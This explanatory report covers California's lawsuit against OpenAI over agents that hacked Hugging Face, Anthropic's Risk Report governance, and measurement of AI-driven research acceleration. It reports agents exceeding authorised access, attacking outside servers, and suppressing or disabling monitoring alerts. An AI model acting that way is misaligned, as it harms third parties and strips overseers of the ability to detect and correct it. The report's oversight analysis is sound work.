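Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" may be the state's phrase, since OpenAI prefers "misaligned model activity". The category could include both an agent that sent one unauthorised question to an outside chatbot and the hundreds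 of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, and that the state points to the Australian portal in reply. The Australian breaches were serious for the government concerned, but viewing non-sensitive statistics is less severe than running code on another company's production servers. The figure of 80 incidents can't be compared directly with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified, because one incident can affect several organisations and another can stay inside OpenAI's own network.

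### Executives, culture and internal reports

Bonta blames the breach on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. NPR reported that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Bonta quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI in the near term, but these quotes are opinions about the technology, not evidence of what the employees told their managers.

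The suit names no executive as a defendant, although it leaves room to add up to 100 more parties. British Columbia's suit and one that Florida filed in June both name Altman. The complaint also groups the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" in its opening lines, so an allegation that "OpenAI" missed the warnings could refer to an engineer on call, the chief executive or the SSC. A finding that the Foundation's directors knew of the warnings would damage the Foundation far more than a finding that nobody told them.

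Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this allegation. If it is true, his office had probably received few or none of the internal messages that would show who raised a concern and who rejected it. His claims about culture would then rest mainly on OpenAI's own publications, press reports and whatever employees have told him privately.

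According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This behaviour is closer to SB 53's category of deceiving the developer than anything known about the Medicare breach. It also undermines incident counts that depend on automatic monitors, because an agent that can switch off an alert may never be counted.

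### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In a statement reported by CNBC and quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said that since July it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases.

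The complaint about being singled out is partly fair. Anthropic's models also breached real organisations, and a company that searches hard and reports what it finds may feel that the state has punished it for doing so. If other laboratories reach the same conclusion, they may search less. But this does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself said. The independent report does little to rebut it either, because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or what its staff had noticed.

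The dispute over cooperation is hard to judge from outside. Bonta sued seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and companies often take longer to hand over internal records. OpenAI could have given several useful briefings in that time and still withheld the documents the state most wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the state's position that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions from the state about the attacks. Bonta could also ask about incidents at his quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers, but his decision to sue suggests he did not think those meetings were enough.

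The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to at most $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends a day reviewing old records. The state may reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers it says OpenAI misled. Even so, an order on how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

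On 22 November, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Shareholders who used that phrase in a Delaware oversight suit would have to prove the directors' bad faith. California probably doesn't need to prove what the directors knew or intended. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by 22 November. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the pre-trial exchange of evidence could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". OpenAI's internal messages from May and June could become public that way, unless the two sides settle first.

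## Anthropic's Risk Reports, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Outsiders may need a lawsuit to learn how OpenAI's managers weighed the warnings of May and June 2026. Anthropic publishes much of its reasoning about danger in its Risk Reports, and outsiders have found mistakes in them. Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the reports, but normally only after the chief executive has decided.

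### How Anthropic makes and approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that sets the rules for the company's Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover a model that only staff use if its risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier.

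Each report covers at least three dangers: AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, AI that sabotages important work, and AI that automates research. For each one, Anthropic must present its test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and whether its decisions to start using new models internally still look reasonable. Managers therefore have a regular chance to correct what they told the board last time.

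Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

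Sending the criticism to the board is a strength. Anthropic's directors should routinely receive their own experts' doubts, whereas OpenAI's might have to ask for them. However, Anthropic's directors receive them after Amodei has made his decision. The board could still overrule him, as a company's board generally can, but the model might already be on sale. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, no committee of Anthropic's directors has an express power under the RSP to halt a release.

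### When the board and the Trust have a vote

The main exception applies when an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. In that case, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This requirement is justified, because a laboratory in a race could use the same argument to defend almost anything.

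| Decision | Who decides | The board's role | The Trust's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | All four | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choose outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Consulted | Must approve |
| Request an extra outside review | The Trust | No stated role | Decides |
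| Change the RSP | The board | Must approve | Consulted |

Management writes the report and so decides which argument it relies on. If the report rates the risk as low in absolute terms, it does not need the marginal argument, and nobody outside management gets a vote. An overoptimistic rating could therefore both mislead the directors and deprive them of their vote. They could still challenge the rating, but only if they noticed the problem.

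### Redactions and compulsory outside review

Anthropic may remove material from the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. The contents list of its February 2026 report, for instance, has a redaction note in place of one appendix's title.

At least 200 employees must receive the full text of a Risk Report. Before July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is too sensitive to share that widely as the company grows. Two hundred is still a lot of readers for a confidential risk assessment, and any of them could notice if the public version left out something important.

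Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and is likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because two years of progress would fit into one.

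Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. The July wording excludes cases where AI speeds up research dramatically but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, which is reasonable. But the definition also determines when outside review is compulsory, so each time Anthropic narrows it, more reports are left without a guaranteed reviewer.

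The Trust can fill this gap. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They should receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A review on that schedule is more useful for the directors' next discussion than for the decision itself. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

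### What version 3.0 changed, including the pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had promised to wait until the safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. It separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it introduced the Risk Reports. An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model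 has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary. The appendix does not require a delay in the more likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped development while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) presented the new version as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

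The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. *Longitudinal review*, published on Anthropic Lies, an anonymous site hostile to the company, calls the change "policy drift under competitive pressure". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the centre where Schuett works, is more sympathetic. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also values the new reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

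The change makes oversight harder for directors. Under the old rule, they could ask whether the required safeguards were in place and expect a yes or a no, but now they have to judge whether a long argument about risk is convincing. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, but a director who wants a pause can now rarely point to a rule that requires one and has to persuade others that it is justified.

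An earlier revision had also left the board with less to check against. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the idea of having the board approve the tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for that to be practical.

### The February 2026 report and its survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields. METR, which helped investigate the agents in the Hugging Face breach, reviewed this part of the report.

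By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, models were scoring so well on most of its autonomy tests that the results could no longer show that a model was below the company's capability threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

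METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that sentence established little. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance of crossing a safety threshold at 40%, which few people would call very low, they could all have chosen that answer and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

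Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR found no reason to think they had been strongly pressured, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had singled out the people with worrying answers, who might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. Like the staff of the invented laboratory in the first section, it had rechecked worrying answers more carefully than reassuring ones.

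One of the five never gave a direct answer. According to METR, the accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model. Still, a director who read that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold would have formed a very different impression from one who read that nearly a third had initially answered differently.

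METR also objected to the survey's wording, which asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It argued that the reasoning had a gap too, because AI might speed up progress enormously without fully automating research, by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfectly designed survey about replacing researchers would not have ruled this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Some of that evidence came from the model's months in public use, so Amodei and the RSO could not have had it when they approved the report. Their conclusion seems to have been right, but the method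 behind it was weak. A board has to worry about that because managers may use the same method again on a more dangerous model.

The RSP did not require this review, and Anthropic deserves credit for seeking it. The company also gave METR an internal critique of the report, the survey questions and some results of its monitoring for faster research. METR had already reviewed an unredacted version of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and published that review in March (METR, 2026).

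The process was slow, however. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing from the text and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future reviews to have no such veto. The RSP's formal procedure is better in this respect, since it stops reviewers only from disclosing confidential information.

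METR published one review of the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. This was a useful precaution, because with only the second review, readers would have had much less reason to notice that the original survey result was wrong.

### Corrections in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change because of recent cybersecurity incidents, while maintaining that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". Zvi was inclined to call the risk "medium".

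It is hard to say who is right because, as Zvi points out, the ratings have no strict definition. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify" risk, but a director cannot tell from verbal ratings whether the danger has doubled or grown a hundredfold. In a risk report on a single model, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before, which suggests that the scale is too coarse to express such changes. Even a rough range of probabilities would let the board compare one report with the next.

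The August report also disclosed a gap in the use of filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from then until April 2026.

The February report therefore came out while the gap was still open. If nobody had noticed the gap by then, the directors were relying on an honest but incomplete account of the safeguards. If somebody had noticed it but the news did not reach the directors, the failure was one of escalation, as with the alert of 27 June at OpenAI. According to Zvi, the August report's section on these weapons also retrospectively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low".

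Zvi lists several other admissions, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He was initially sceptical of Risk Reports but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. His view of the August report was moderately positive, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Readers of the public version cannot check whether it did, but an outside reviewer with the full text could check at least part of this. The Trust had the power to request such a review but did not request one for this report.

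The directors may also hear about some decisions late. Anthropic reviewed the risks of an unreleased model called Model 2 before staff began to use it. According to Zvi, this review was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic sensibly restricted Model 2 at first to better-controlled parts of the company. But internal use can be the riskiest stage, as the Hugging Face breach suggests, and the RSP requires managers to defend such decisions only in a later Risk Report.

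### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of all these reports, whether or not the company found them justified. Anthropic must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

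A complaint about the RSO's conduct must also go to a member of the board, which is a clear improvement on Meta's planned procedure. The RSO and the chief executive together approve every Risk Report, so a complaint that they had knowingly approved a misleading one should reach a director. The RSP has no such rule for a complaint about the chief executive alone, and it does not specify who would investigate one. The alternative recipient is an executive, who may well report to the chief executive.

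A separate document describes the procedure in more detail. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revision that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, which works on whistleblowing at AI companies, noted that the procedure covers only the RSP and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. AIWI also thought that outside research partners and testing organisations could probably use the procedure, which would give Anthropic a few informants whose jobs do not depend on the company.

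The breaches that Anthropic has disclosed under the RSP's name are minor. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some tests of autonomy without first updating the policy, which arguably required it to.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
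- One set of tests was not designed to show that models were a safe distance below the danger level, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were probably the most serious, because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is. The company said it was now tracking such gaps. For the late tests, it also relaxed the rule, extending the interval from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed and poorer tests. That may be true, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would make the same argument.

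It is less clear whether the missing biological weapons filters broke the policy. Since 2024 the RSP had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, and contractors may have qualified. Under version 3, Anthropic must either keep to the practices it describes in a Risk Report or track and report significant departures from them. Anthropic can therefore lapse, disclose the lapse and still comply. This encourages candour, but it also means that the board can learn little from a clean compliance record about how well the safeguards worked. The outside review of the RSP that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, because it covers whether the company followed the procedures, not whether its judgments were sound.

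### How the Trust elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, a special class of Anthropic stock that lets it elect some of the directors. The proportion of directors it elects was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, quotes Anthropic's 2023 announcement that the Trust would "elect a majority of the board within 4 years", or by September 2027. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

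The first trustees, in 2023, were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health charities; Zach Robinson of the effective altruism movement; and Paul Christiano, the researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny and Christiano later left. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so neither management nor investors can fill the Trust with allies. When Christiano left, the Trust lost the trustee best able to judge whether a survey of 16 researchers was good evidence, so its power to call in outside experts is now more valuable.

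Shareholders can override the Trust in some circumstances. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Critics see it as a way for investors to remove the Trust once it becomes inconvenient. The danger depends on how large the majority must be and who holds the votes. Anthropic Lies objects that the trust agreement itself is not public.

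The Trust's powers over Risk Reports are easier to remove. They come from the RSP, and the board only has to consult the Trust before changing it. If the directors voted to end the Trust's right to request outside reviews, the Trust's main remedy would be to elect different directors when it could. OpenAI's safety committee has more protection, through the company's agreement with California.

### What a stock market listing changes

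Anthropic's share offering of November 2026 should make at least some of the Trust's terms easier to check, because a company that sells shares to the American public must file its charter and explain who elects its directors. The complaint about secrecy may therefore soon be out of date. The offering could also make it harder for shareholders to assemble the large majority needed to override the Trust, if thousands of small investors hold the shares and many of them never vote. But if the founders and a few large investors keep most of the votes, an override would be about as easy as before.

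The listing also exposes Anthropic to lawsuits over its Risk Reports. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and a statement that the risk of catastrophe is very low could be grounds for a suit if it were misleading. Executives would have a new reason to make sure the survey figures are right, but also a reason to let lawyers make the reports vaguer. That would be a loss, because much of the value of the August report lay in admissions that a cautious lawyer might have cut.

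Once Anthropic's shares are in the big stock market indexes, anyone with an ordinary pension fund may own a little of the company, so Anthropic will probably struggle to find outside reviewers unless it allows them trivial holdings.

### Whether the Trust is a real check

The main argument for the Trust is that it can choose directors who could dismiss the chief executive. The trustees also receive regular briefings on new models and share a veto over decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic gave them their power over outside reviews when it could have left the policy unchanged.

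Nearly everything the trustees know comes from the executives they are meant to help oversee. The directors the trustees elect still owe duties to the shareholders, as *Anthropic Lies* points out. The Trust also has no general veto over releases, so in ordinary cases it can object to a decision but cannot block it.

The second case seems stronger for day-to-day safety decisions, and the first seems stronger for who runs the company. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that the power to replace a chief executive is hard to use without evidence that other people will accept. The trustees could get such evidence by requesting outside reviews, which would be much easier than confronting Amodei. The August report was a good occasion to start, given its raised risk rating and the eleven months of missing filters. Counting from August, the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

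## How laboratories measure AI's contribution to their own research

Anthropic's next Risk Report will have to address how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, stricter rules can apply once automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so a board could make different decisions if the speed-up were 1.5 times rather than 2.5 times. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Published figures for Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 to about 12, mostly because they measure different things.

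### What developers believed and what METR timed

The simplest method is to ask staff how much AI helps them. METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, had already tested how well developers judge their own speed. Its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), followed 16 experienced programmers working on their own established projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and they recorded how long the work took.

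Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

This was a small trial of tools from the first half of 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant probably had less to offer them than it would have offered a newcomer. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, because these developers were wrong even about whether the tools made them faster or slower.

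In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial, now using newer tools, finished tasks 18% faster with AI than without it. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster with AI. Both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.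 Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and began redesigning the study.

A laboratory would find it harder to run such a trial on itself, because few executives would make half their researchers work without AI for three months while competitors carried on. Companies have turned to other measures, and one is still to ask their employees. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model. METR also considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's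 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the whole company's.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates research and engineering work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI and does not depend on employees' impressions of their own speed. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

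Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, and Claude finds the cause and a working fix, Claude has led that task. The researcher still chose the problem and decided whether to accept the answer. A director who heard only that Claude leads a quarter of the research might think it sets the research agenda.

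The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised much of it to that level by August. Publishing the full distribution across the six levels each time would show whether this happened.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack and other internal work records. Such records are cheaper to collect than timed experiments and cover ordinary work, including tasks nobody would have submitted to METR's trial. But they overrepresent work that leaves a written trace, since an agent can log every step while two researchers who abandon a project over lunch may write nothing down. The result also depends on how Anthropic weighs a small repair against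 the design of a new training method.

### AI models as raters

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. There is a good practical case for using models, since people could hardly read enough internal records to produce such a figure regularly. But a model may give too much credit to an agent that describes its own work confidently and at length. Replacing the rater with a newer model could also change the index even if the work stayed the same.

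Other researchers rely on AI in much the same way. Epoch AI examined changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and used three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. Using three models reduces the effect of errors specific to one model, but not of errors they all make.

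A company can test its raters with fairly little effort by having experienced researchers rate a few hundred tasks without seeing the model's scores, then comparing the two sets of ratings. Before switching raters, it can also have the old and new ones score the same month's records. A director can accept the model and the researchers disagreeing on a tenth of the tasks at the AL4 boundary, but the 26% figure means little if they disagree on half.

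### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) That range includes a doubling but does not establish one. The estimate and the index were published in the same month and may seem hard to reconcile.

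They are compatible because a project also depends on the parts that AI has not sped up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the original working time becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 26 days of that work ten times as fast. Those 26 days shrink to 2.6 and the other 74 remain, so the project takes 76.6 days, which is only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days.

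At Anthropic, AI also helps with most of the remaining work. Suppose another 64 days' work goes 1.5 times as fast, taking about 43 days, and the last 10 days do not change. The project now takes a little over 55 days. That is about 1.8 times as fast, less than double the original pace, even though AI is involved in 90% of the work and leads 26% of it.

The speeds in this example are invented, and Anthropic's 26% may not correspond to 26% of anyone's time. A different step can also become the slowest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If the extra code in the example added ten days of review, the project would take about 65 days and the speed-up would fall to about 1.5.

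### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from August to October 2026, and METR's estimate was higher than either of the company's own. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This was a judgment about well-specified tasks, and METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

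The most concrete support comes from an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This method measures what the company's research produced, so it doesn't require working out who did each task. But according to Infobae, METR warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

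The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in its system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A board that saw only the figure for released models would see an earlier stage of the company's progress. Unreleased models can also cause security breaches, as the Hugging Face breach came largely from a model that OpenAI had not released.

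METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the explanation. A rate of 1.9 times the old one is a 90% increase, and 80% of that increase is 72 percentage points, so on these central estimates AI alone sped up the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation at the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4, so AI may or may not have doubled Anthropic's pace.

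In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning level. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, by her reading of the new assessment, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

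Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising that the company would report in the following weeks on where it stands against its policy. In the meantime, outsiders can't determine the size of the speed-up themselves, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment.

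### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. The company had announced the goal a year earlier, and it also judged whether it had met the goal.

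OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. It added that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks of several days presumably need even more.

This does not contradict the claim, since OpenAI promised an intern that works under direction, and human interns need plenty of help. But a one-sentence correction and an hour of rescue work both count as interventions, even though they have very different effects on how much time a researcher saves. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the results and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the success rate. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to check, the published rate is too high.

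The figure that attracted the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI converts the agents' running time into eight-hour days, so an agent that runs for 24 hours adds three workdays whether it solves the problem or makes no progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

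Some of OpenAI's less striking evidence is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. This suggests that agents have removed one source of delay, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become as a result.

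OpenAI is also cautious about its other measures. Its researchers ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that it also had much more computing power. It expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

### More code and more finished work

Code output is among the easiest things for a laboratory to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the laboratories. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

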